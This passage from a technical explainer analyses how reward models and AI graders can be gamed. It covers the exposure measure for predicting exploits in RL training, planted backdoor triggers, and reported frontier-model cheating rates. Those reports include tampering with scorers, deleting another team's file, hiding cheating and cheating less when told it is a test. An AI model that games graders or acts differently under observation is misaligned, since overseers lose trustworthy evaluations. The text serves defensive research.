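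One of the activation methods needs no such input. It splits each recorded activation into the part that favours the fragment and the rest, then recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest fragments, while recombination gave estimates that were too high. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer the high estimates, because an estimate of zero could hide a real danger.

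The Alignment Research Center has since moved to a more ambitious aim, and its *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. If each holds on one input in a million and the model's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$. But if the same rare inputs trigger all three conditions, the probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

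The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that, given a suitable description of a network's structure, an algorithm can always estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same computation. ARC has algorithms that do this for some simple networks with random weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes what is still missing, including good ways to find the structure that training creates and to handle real-world inputs. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists estimating rare probabilities, with or without sampling, as an open problem.

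Nobody can yet use this approach to certify a reward model. Even a working version would need a gold label that a computer can calculate, which rules out essays and other work without an answer key. Similarly, in ARC's example, a model that can fool the catastrophe detector could cause catastrophes that the estimate leaves out.

### What must hold for evaluators

The two forecasting studies, by Jones and colleagues and by Angell and colleagues, concern harmful outputs. Neither measured how often a policy can game an evaluator, so their accuracy figures may not apply to gaming. To adapt the methods, a tester would replace a query's risk with the chance that one response from a stated policy is bad but passes. The worst query would then be the input most likely to draw such a response from that policy.

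The forecasts also need a quantity that rises gradually before the evaluator fails. If a tester submits one fixed string to a grader that always gives the same verdict on the same input, the chance of passing is 0 or 1 on each input, and the tester has no line to fit. The tester could instead record the probability the grader assigns to YES, even when it prints NO. Suppose the submitted string is a blank space, and the grader assigns YES a probability of 0.1% on most problems and 20% on a few. A line fitted to these probabilities could then predict how often the probability exceeds 50%, which would make the grader print YES.

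Jones and colleagues did something similar with two-option questions about actions such as seeking power. They took test sets in which no system prompt led the model to give the bad option a probability above 50%, and forecast how often other system prompts would. Their average error was 1.05 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.10 for the simpler method.

For a reward model, the tester could use the gap between a bad response's score and the threshold. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) bases its forecasts on a similar measure, a score for how close an agent comes to failing on each task.

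A gradual score also lets a tester estimate the rate of a rare event in stages. Suppose 10% of bad responses score above 0.5, 10% of those score above 0.7, and 10% of those score above 0.8. Then one bad response in 1,000 scores above 0.8, and the tester never had to measure a rate below 10%. At each stage after the first, the tester generates new responses similar to the ones that passed the last threshold. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long outputs, with as few as 200 evaluations. The researchers drew the prompts from an artificial distribution and warn that their results are not estimates of how often this happens in real use.

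Label errors become more serious as the event gets rarer. If one response in 1,000 were wrongly labeled as a case, false alarms would outnumber a single real case in a million by about 1,000 to 1. But a forecast based on the ten highest scores depends on only ten inputs, so experts can check the responses to those inputs carefully.

A forecast also holds only if the inputs and the policy stay the same. In EleutherAI's experiment, the exploit rate rose from 0.029% to 61% during training, so a forecast based on the starting policy would soon have been wrong. Whether an exploit grows like this depends partly on its exposure, which is how often the policy writes the pattern multiplied by how often the evaluator accepts it. For a fixed policy, a tester with 10,000 inputs can check the method by forecasting from 1,000 of them and comparing the forecast with the results on the other 9,000.

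### Isolated flaws and planted triggers

A line through the ten highest scores can predict only failures that develop gradually. The checker that accepted off-by-one answers failed abruptly, when the reference answer was 10,000 or more. If every reference answer in a test set is below 10,000, this checker will give the same scores, and therefore the same forecast, as one without the flaw. Adding more problems with small answers would make the line more precise but no more likely to reveal the flaw.

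Gaming through a planted trigger, or backdoor, is even harder to estimate. Someone with access to an evaluator's training data might teach the evaluator to accept any response that contains a particular phrase. UK AISI warns that it may be impossible to detect a backdoor before the trigger appears. Responses without the phrase would get normal scores, so there would be no trend to extrapolate and no intermediate stage to reach. Importance sampling would work only if the altered model used to generate responses happened to write the phrase.

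Wu and Hilton discuss an extreme case involving SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a practically unpredictable 256-bit number. If a model misbehaves only when this number has one particular value, no feasible search will find an input that triggers the misbehavior. But anyone who can see this rule in the model's structure can treat the numbers as random and estimate the probability at about $2^{-256}$. ARC hopes to make this kind of estimate for trained networks. Because such a rule might be hidden in a network's finished weights, ARC plans to monitor training and record structure as it forms.

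Even a correct estimate would only partly show how often an evaluator with a planted phrase can be gamed. The phrase might appear by chance in fewer than one response in a billion, but someone who knows it can put it in every response they submit.

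## Predicting which flaws training will exploit

Training can reward an exploit only after the policy has written it, so the gameable share alone isn't enough to predict which flaws training will exploit. Suppose grader A accepts one particular string of 12 random letters on every problem, grader B accepts a blank space on 20% of problems, and neither has any other weakness. A's gameable share is 100% and B's is 20%, but training is much more likely to exploit B, because a policy will almost never write those 12 letters by chance and may well submit a blank space now and then.

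Exposure takes both factors into account:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

A pattern's exposure multiplied by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. Lyu and colleagues used steps of 256 responses, eight to each of 32 problems. If a policy writes a lone "{" 4% of the time, about ten of the 256 responses will be "{". The fine-tuned verifier that accepts "{" on 63% of problems will reward about 6.5 of them, and its base model, which accepts it on 13%, will reward about 1.3. In the main experiment, the policy never exploited a pattern that started below 1.92 rewarded exploits per step.

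### Predictions recorded before training

The policy in this experiment was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that almost never writes any of the 14 known patterns on its own. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 exploits per step, so Lyu and colleagues made the patterns more common before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with bad strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they trained three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared once at each share. The shares didn't depend on how often the judges accepted the patterns, so the experiment could separate the effect of a pattern's frequency from the effect of its acceptance rate.

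The researchers then measured how often each of seven judges accepted each string on 471 maths problems, and how often each version of the policy wrote it. They recorded the exposures and ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps each, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. In the three control runs, which had no seeded patterns, the policy exploited nothing.

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither factor.

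A second measure covers all the patterns, including those the policy never exploited. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the 24 runs with the study's four main judges:

| Score used for prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 |
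| Propensity alone | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary responses | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate does nearly as well as exposure here, partly because many of the comparisons are easy. One of the four judges, xVerify, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems, so both scores correctly rank its patterns near the bottom. Predicting which pattern comes first is harder, and the difference in accuracy between the two scores is much larger.

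The predictions in the last row, which assumed that less accurate judges would be easier to exploit, did worse than guessing. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the base model on the policy's ordinary responses (97.9% against 93.3%), but the policy exploited the verifier in all three runs on hard problems and the base model in only one of three. Each judge also has a single accuracy figure for all patterns, so accuracy cannot predict which pattern a policy will exploit.

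The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent tests. To get more evidence, Lyu and colleagues built six new versions with only two seeded patterns each, pairing a pattern that had the higher propensity with one that had the higher false-positive rate. The table shows one run from each of three pairs.

| Seeded pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Rewarded exploits expected per step | Exploited first |
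|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| Claim of correctness with no working | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Lone "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Claim of correctness with no working | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| Text posing as a system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In all six runs, the policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first. Predicting from false-positive rates alone would have picked out the wrong pattern in the first two pairs, and predicting from propensities alone would have done so in the third.

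Exposure also gave a rough idea of when exploitation would start. In the main runs, the step $t$ at which it began followed

$$\log t \approx 5.64 - 1.03 \log x$$

where $x$ is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. For the 6.5 in the "{" example, this gives about step 41. Doubling the exposure roughly halves the time, as one would expect if a policy needs a few hundred rewards to learn an exploit. In the six new runs, exploitation started somewhat early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, but always within the range recorded in advance.

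### Why hard problems make exploitation more likely

In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited judges only on hard problems, although the judges accepted the patterns equally often on easy ones. With the four main judges, this difference appeared in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs. In the other five, the policies did not exploit the judge on either kind of problem.

The way GRPO calculates advantages can explain this. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of the responses in a group, and accepts the pattern with probability $f$. Ignoring a small correction for group size, a response with the pattern gets an advantage of $(1-q)/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ if it passes and $-q/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ if it fails. Its average advantage is therefore

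$$\frac{f(1-q) - (1-f)q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \frac{f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Training favours the pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the other responses in the group. Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of responses on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. A "{" that passes 63% of the time therefore has an average advantage of about +1.0 on the hard problems and slightly below zero on the easy ones. If it passes only 13% of the time, its average advantage is negative even on the hard problems.

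Multiplying this average by the propensity predicts exploitation slightly better than exposure does, with an AUROC of 0.993 in the same 24 runs. The improvement comes mainly from easy problems, where some patterns had high exposure but the policy never exploited them. A developer who knows the evaluator's false-positive rates should therefore also measure how often the policy's ordinary work passes.

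Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources. But the effect is in the direction the formula predicts, and the gap in acceptance between hard and easy problems remained when the researchers looked at one source alone.

### Repairs and later exploits

A natural response to an exposure audit is to block the most dangerous pattern. Lyu and colleagues simulated this in four further runs, using a hand-written rule to reject one pattern in each. In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. This didn't change which pattern the policy exploited, because it had been exploiting a different one.

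In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy then exploited another pattern, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the run where exposure failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems and the policy's ordinary responses 26% of the time, so by the formula above, the policy had almost nothing to gain from that pattern.

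Blocking one string therefore helps little when others have similar exposures. A developer would have to lower the exposure of every pattern the policy is likely to write, or find an evaluator like xVerify that rarely accepts any of them.

The first exploit also doesn't always last. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the pattern that lost at first had the higher false-positive rate, that pattern had replaced the first one by step 300. Once "{" fills most of a group, honest answers are too rare to matter, and the judge accepts about 69% of the group. "Thought process:" passes 86% of the time, so by the formula it now has an average advantage of about +0.4. This only works if the policy still writes it occasionally. In the fourth run, the other pattern had disappeared from the policy's responses, so it could not take over.

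Exposure therefore better predicts which flaws a policy will exploit first, while the false-positive rate may matter more for how the policy behaves by the end of training. Exposure matters most to someone who plans to stop training at the first sign of exploitation, but both measures matter for a run left unattended for a week.

### What the experiment leaves open

All of this evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on maths problems with whole-number answers. In the main runs, bad strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which no developer would do on purpose. In the two-pattern runs the share was 3% to 3.8%, which is closer to what accidental contamination might look like, but those runs cover only two judges.

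The level of 1.92 rewards per step, or 0.75% of the responses in a step, probably also depends on settings such as the batch size, the learning rate and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A longer run also gives the policy more time to exploit rarer patterns. With 4,000 samples, the researchers could be 95% confident that a pattern they never saw would earn at most 0.19 rewards per step. At that initial rate, it would earn at most 57 rewards over 300 steps, while every pattern the policy exploited had first collected at least 234. Over 3,000 steps, it could earn up to 570.

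This kind of audit also covers only the patterns on its list. Larger policies may find others, and may not do so by accident. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models using a test program with three known loopholes. In the main experiment, with a 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

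At checkpoints during training, the researchers showed the model a solution and asked whether it was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might pass without being correct. The model first got better at judging correctness, then at predicting test results, and then at reasoning about exploits. All three improved before cheating became common, and the scores predicted which checkpoints would later lead to heavy cheating, even when little cheating was visible. When the researchers switched to a correct reward, open cheating stopped but the scores stayed high, and cheating quickly returned when they restored the flawed reward.

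The evaluator here was a program, not a learned model, so the result may not carry over directly to learned evaluators. Still, it suggests that a capable policy's propensity for an exploit can change a lot during training as it learns what the evaluator checks. Measuring exposure again at several checkpoints would be a sensible precaution.

### What happens when a policy optimises a learned score

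Research on overoptimisation asks how the quality of a policy's work changes as it gets better at earning a learned reward. The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a large reward model as the gold label, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the change in the gold score fitted a simple curve:

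$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence}}$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how useful the smaller reward model is at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) states that best-of-n can move a model from its starting point by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 4, which best-of-n reaches with about 150 samples.

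Not every imperfect reward model produces this rise and fall. Wahi points out that adding a constant to every true score leaves the ranking unchanged and does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* distinguishes four cases as selection gets stronger: the true reward keeps rising, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start. It proposes finding the best number of samples with a one-time calibration on responses that have both true and reward-model scores.

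The earlier best-of-n example, with a blank that turns up once in 1,000 tries and gets the top score, also connects the rise and fall to the gameable share. Suppose the model solves the problem one time in six, and the reward model otherwise ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer with probability

$$(1 - 0.001)^n - \left(1 - 0.001 - \tfrac{1}{6}\right)^n$$

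which is the chance that the set contains no blank, minus the chance that it contains neither a blank nor a correct answer. This is 17% for one sample, about 97% for 29 samples, and 37% for 1,000. If the blank fools the reward model on only 10% of such problems, the overall rate at 1,000 samples is about 94%, and it falls towards 90% as $n$ grows. The gameable share therefore limits how much accuracy best-of-n can eventually lose, and the propensity determines how many samples it takes before the loss begins.

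The same thing can happen when a developer optimises only a prompt, not the model's weights. Wahi describes a production system where a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that satisfied an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

### Low average error and a bad policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that training a reward model to a very low average error isn't enough to rule out these problems. For any fixed average error above zero, there are training distributions on which a reward model can reach that error and still lead to a policy that does badly by the true reward. This can happen even if training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

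A reward model's average error weights each response by how common it is in the model's data, and optimisation changes how common it is. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model is exactly right except on a blank response, which it scores 1 instead of 0. If blanks make up one response in 10,000, the average error is 0.0001. If a policy learns to write only blanks, the average error on its responses rises to 1. The problem of the induced distribution applies to responses as well, so it arises even when the developer keeps the list of questions the same.

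Fluri and colleagues also prove that, for a given data distribution that covers every possible behaviour, a low enough average error does guarantee a good policy. But the rarer the least common behaviour is, the lower the error must be. In the example, the developer would need an average error well below 0.0001 to rule out a serious mistake about blanks. For text, the guarantee is unattainable in practice because most possible responses never occur in any dataset.

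The result describes the worst case. It doesn't show that a typical reward model will lead to a bad policy, and it assumes a policy that is good at finding the highest reward. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, many judges had flaws that the policy didn't find in 300 steps of training.

### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reach a much more reassuring conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, where they add noise to the reward and train language models on it. Their result is easy to reconcile with the others if the errors don't depend on what the response says. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts any bad response with probability $e$ and wrongly rejects any good one with probability $d$. A policy that solves a fraction $c$ of the problems earns on average

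$$c(1-d) + (1-c)e = e + c(1 - d - e)$$

As long as $d + e$ is below 1, the only way to increase reward is to solve more problems. With $d$ and $e$ both at 10%, each extra percentage point of correct answers adds 0.8 points of reward instead of 1, so learning may be slower, but training still favors correct answers. Some wrong responses are rewarded by chance in any one step, but no kind of wrong response is more likely to be rewarded than another, so these chance rewards average out over many steps.

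A second verifier might also accept 10% of the policy's wrong responses, but only because it passes every blank response and the policy leaves blank a tenth of the problems it fails. A test on ordinary responses would find the same false-positive rate for both verifiers. But with the second, the policy can raise its reward on hard problems to 100% by leaving them all blank, which makes that verifier useless for training, while the first is probably good enough.

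The added-noise result shows how much random error training can tolerate. It is weak evidence about errors that a policy can repeat at will, because random noise gives the policy no bad pattern to learn. Fluri and colleagues' result covers repeatable errors, however rare, but doesn't show whether training will exploit them. Exposure is meant for a tester who has a list of repeatable errors and wants to know which of them matter for a particular policy.

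A developer can tell the two kinds of error apart by grouping the evaluator's false positives. If wrong responses of every length, format and style pass at about the same rate, the errors behave like noise. If most false positives share a feature that the policy could easily add to any response, that is a warning sign even when the overall rate is low. Real evaluators make both kinds of error, so developers should still look for patterns after a reassuring result about noise.

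### How often current models exploit graders

The exploit rate of a finished model is the share of runs in which it cheats on a given set of tasks. It can differ greatly from the gameable share. If every task in a test has a loophole and a model uses one in 1% of its runs, the exploit rate is 1% and the gameable share is 100%. The figures below also include tampering with code and breaking rules, so they don't separately measure how often models fool a learned evaluator.

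*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds results from the same test for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
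| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The range is very wide for models released within a fairly short time, so training must make a large difference. The test defines cheating broadly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes it as including tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is bad behaviour, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent would send a grader a blank answer.

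The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, where a model has to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system without breaking the task's rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

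AISI counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked, and treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that flagged attempts may have missed some. It found no clear trend between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. Asking the models could not replace monitoring, since they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

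*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on an earlier set of tasks with deliberate opportunities for shortcuts. The models exploited the tasks between 0% and 13.9% of the time. These rates are lower than Gray Swan's, but the two sets of rates aren't comparable because the tasks and definitions differ.

Even for one model, the rate depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

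Seeing an exploit immediately raises an agent's propensity to use it, without any training. Exposure measured on agents working alone could therefore far understate the exposure of agents that share their work. Rejecting a known exploit may not be enough either, if other agents can still read it and try it on a different grader.

Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding a single line that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. In one environment, the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author ran the tests in a couple of days, chose the wording that seemed most likely to have an effect, and calls the results very tentative. If other tests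 confirm them, low cheating rates on a recognisable benchmark could partly reflect the model's awareness of the test, and the same model might cheat more often in ordinary use.

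## How a measured share compares with worst-case robustness results

The gameable share is an average over inputs but a worst case over responses, because one working response is enough to make an input count. Most research on robustness takes the worst case over both. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, defines adversarial robustness as

$$1 - \sup_{a} \text{Risk}(a, f)$$

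where $f$ is the model and $a$ ranges over every attack the attacker may use. How closely this matches the gameable share depends on what counts as an attack. If risk is an error rate and an attack can choose a different response for each input, the highest risk is the gameable share. If an attack is one fixed string, it is the highest false-positive rate of any string. Worst-case robustness in the strict sense requires the highest risk to be zero on every input considered.

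### What each result implies about the other

A certificate is a proof that no allowed response can fool the evaluator on a given input. Here is what certificates and searches imply for a list of 10,000 inputs, all equally likely:

| Result | Gameable share | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for all inputs | 0% | None |
| Certificates for half the inputs | At most 50% | Unknown |
| One successful attack | 0.01% to 100% | At least as bad as this one |
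| Successful attacks on 1% of inputs | 1% to 100% | At least as bad as the worst one found |
| A search that finds nothing | 0% to 100% | Unknown |

Certificates are easy to get when the gaming party has few options. If it can submit only three strings, and the grader always gives the same verdict on the same text, trying all three on a problem shows whether the grader can be gamed on that problem. Certificates are far harder to get for free text, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows more than $10^{4300}$ possible responses of 1,000 words. Mu and Lim point out a similar difficulty with images, where even a small image of a handwritten digit can have more than $10^{200}$ neighbours for an attacker to try.

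Successful attacks give a lower bound on the share of problems where a grader can be fooled, and certificates give an upper bound. If a search fools a grader on 12% of the problems on a list and proofs rule this out for another 50%, the share for that list is between 12% and 50%. Mu and Lim note that the gap between such bounds often stays large, and that models rarely improve much on both bounds.

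A small share of failures doesn't limit how bad those failures can be. This may not matter much for a maths grader, because the worst outcome on any one problem is an undeserved YES. But an AI judge that approves changes to a company's software could fail on only 0.1% of them and still approve one that deletes the customer database.

### Why errors can lie close to almost every input

Several theorems suggest that worst-case robustness is impossible in some high-dimensional spaces. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that any set containing a noticeable fraction of the points, such as 1%, is close to almost all the others. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that if a classifier errs on a fixed fraction of the inputs in such a space, almost every input is close to a misclassified one.

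Suppose each input is a record of 10,000 fair coin flips, and a classifier errs only on records with at least 5,117 heads, which are about 1% of all records. A typical record has about 5,000 heads, so changing 117 flips turns it into an error. Changing at most 234 flips, or 2.3% of the record, is enough for 99% of records. No other set of errors covering 1% of records would be harder to reach.

The number of flips the attacker needs to change grows with the square root of the record's length, so the share falls as records get longer. With a million flips, the attacker needs to change only about 0.23% of them.

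Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, express the limit as a function of the error rate $\alpha$ and the distance $b$ that an attacker may move an input:

$$h(\mu, \alpha, b) = \inf_E \{\mu(E_b) : \mu(E) \ge \alpha\}$$

Here $\mu(E)$ is the probability of a set of inputs $E$, and $E_b$ contains every input within distance $b$ of that set. The function gives the smallest possible share of inputs within distance $b$ of an error. For the coin flips, with $\alpha$ at 1% and $b$ at 234, that share is about 99%.

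The researchers then estimated this function for standard image datasets. In most settings, the best robustly trained classifiers made many more errors under attack than concentration makes unavoidable. Concentration is therefore not the only cause of their weakness, and better classifiers may be possible.

The assumptions behind the theorems may also fail on real data. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data put a large probability on sets of small volume. Text seems likely to meet this condition, since nearly all possible strings of characters are gibberish. If it does, a robust evaluator still isn't guaranteed to exist, but results about evenly spread inputs may not apply.

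Worst-case results also differ in what they count as an adversarial example. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) separates theorems about any change in a classifier's prediction from theorems about real errors. Only the theorems about errors are relevant here, because a grader's verdict can change without anyone gaming it, as when someone corrects a wrong answer and the verdict goes from NO to YES.

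Those theorems apply only partly to free-form responses. The version closest to text assumes that each part of the input varies independently, but the words of a proof depend heavily on one another. The theorem also assumes that the grader accepts at least some bad responses to a given problem, so it does not imply that every problem is gameable.

Where bad responses do pass, the theorem adds little to the measured share. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody allow an "error" to be any undesired event, so a tester could take one problem and count every bad response that passes as an error. If these made up 1% of a concentrated set of responses, almost every response would be a short edit away from one. But a single such response is already enough for the problem to count as gameable. Closeness matters more for someone who can change only a small part of existing work, such as an author rewriting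 the abstract of a finished paper.

A policy's outputs during training don't have to stay close to any particular answer. A proof that small edits never fool a grader would not show that a blank answer can't fool it, because a blank answer is very far from a page of correct working.

### Robustness to most changes

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a standard between average accuracy and worst-case robustness. They make random changes to an input and accept a small fraction $\rho$ of errors. The failure rate is the share of inputs with more errors than that:

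$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_{\delta \sim r}\big(h(x+\delta) \ne y\big) > \rho\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label and $\delta$ is a random change drawn from a distribution $r$. If $\rho$ is 1%, an image counts as robust when the classifier labels it correctly under at least 99% of the changes.

The table compares three ways of training a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. Both the random changes and the attack could alter each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255.

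| Training method | Correct on unchanged images | Robust to 99% of random changes | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Against a standard attack | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| For probabilistic robustness | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Robey and colleagues' method performs best against random changes and worst against the attack. On nearly 88% of the images, at least 99% of random changes are harmless, but the attack produces a harmful one.

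The large number of dimensions partly explains the difference. Suppose only one direction of change can push an image towards the wrong label. An attacker can put the whole change into that direction, but a random change spreads over all directions. With 10,000 dimensions, the part of a random change that points in the harmful direction is typically about a hundredth of the size of the whole change. Robey and colleagues prove that, for a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes, the accuracy lost by requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, while the accuracy lost by requiring worst-case robustness does not.

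To apply the idea to an evaluator, a tester would replace the random changes with random bad responses, but the results could be very different from the gameable share. In the earlier sampling example, a bad response has a 0.5% chance of fooling evaluator B on every input. On a tenth of inputs, it has a 5% chance of fooling evaluator A, and on the rest it has no chance. With $\rho$ at 1%, A fails on 10% of inputs and B on none. Yet 1,000 tries per input would game A on 10% of inputs and B on 99.3%.

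Probabilistic robustness averages over responses, which is reasonable if nobody chooses them for their scores. This is roughly true at the start of training, when the policy simply samples its responses, but reinforcement learning then makes responses that pass more common.

Averaging makes both training and testing easier. Robey and colleagues construct learning problems in which probabilistic robustness needs a fixed number of training examples, while worst-case robustness needs a number that grows with $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$, where $\rho_0$ is the smallest tolerance for which the fixed number is enough. Reducing $\rho_0$ from one in a thousand to one in a million roughly doubles the number of examples needed for worst-case robustness. Other learning problems may behave differently.

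The zero-success bound also applies to random responses to a single input, so about 300 failures in a row put their success rate below about 1%. But no number of random failures can prove that every possible response would fail.

Later work tries to make the measure easier to use. Mu and Lim object that the tolerance is another number to justify, and that nobody can verify the definition exactly from a finite sample. Their alternative, tower robustness, uses hypothesis tests to estimate a model's probability of failure. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when the distribution of changes is unknown, and *PRBench* (2025) offers a standard benchmark. People testing evaluators often don't know the distribution either, but a better estimate of average behaviour still doesn't show whether some response can game the evaluator.

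### Covering most attack types can leave the worst one

A tester might hope to limit the worst failure by finding and repairing most kinds of attack. Shihab and Afrin prove that the fraction of kinds repaired cannot provide such a limit, and they test the idea on process reward models. They measure severity by exploit gain:

$$\ell(x, \tau) = \mathbf{1}\{x \text{ is correct and } \tau(x) \text{ is wrong}\} \times \max\big(0,\; S(\tau(x)) - S(x)\big)$$

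Here $x$ is a solution together with its problem, $\tau$ is an edit and $S$ is the reward model's score. If an edit makes a correct answer wrong and raises the score from 0.70 to 0.85, the gain is 0.15. If the answer stays correct or the score falls, the gain is zero.

They sort edits into types and define a type's severity as the largest gain that any edit of that type can achieve. They also distinguish three kinds of coverage: the types a search has tried, the types in which it found an exploit, and the types shown to be safe after a repair. A guarantee needs proof of safety because a search can miss exploits.

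Suppose a fraction $f$ of the types have a severity of at most $\eta$ after repair, and no other type exceeds $U$. The average severity is then at most

$$f\eta + (1-f)U$$

If $f$ is 96%, $\eta$ is 0.02 and $U$ is 1, the average is below 0.06, but the worst type may still have a severity of 1. $U$ must also allow for side effects, since retraining a model against some attacks can make it more vulnerable to others.

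No formula based on coverage alone can guarantee that the severity of the worst type has fallen. Suppose every type is equally severe, and a developer perfectly repairs all but one. With enough types, coverage can be arbitrarily close to 100%, but the remaining type is as severe as before.

Shihab and Afrin illustrated this on their artificial grid of attack types, where the highest severity was 1. They repaired whatever their search had reached after a given number of tries:

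| Types repaired | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not improve the worst case. At 96% coverage, severity was still 0.62, whereas it would have been about 0.04 if it had fallen in proportion to the rise in coverage. At 99.8% coverage, only one type remained.

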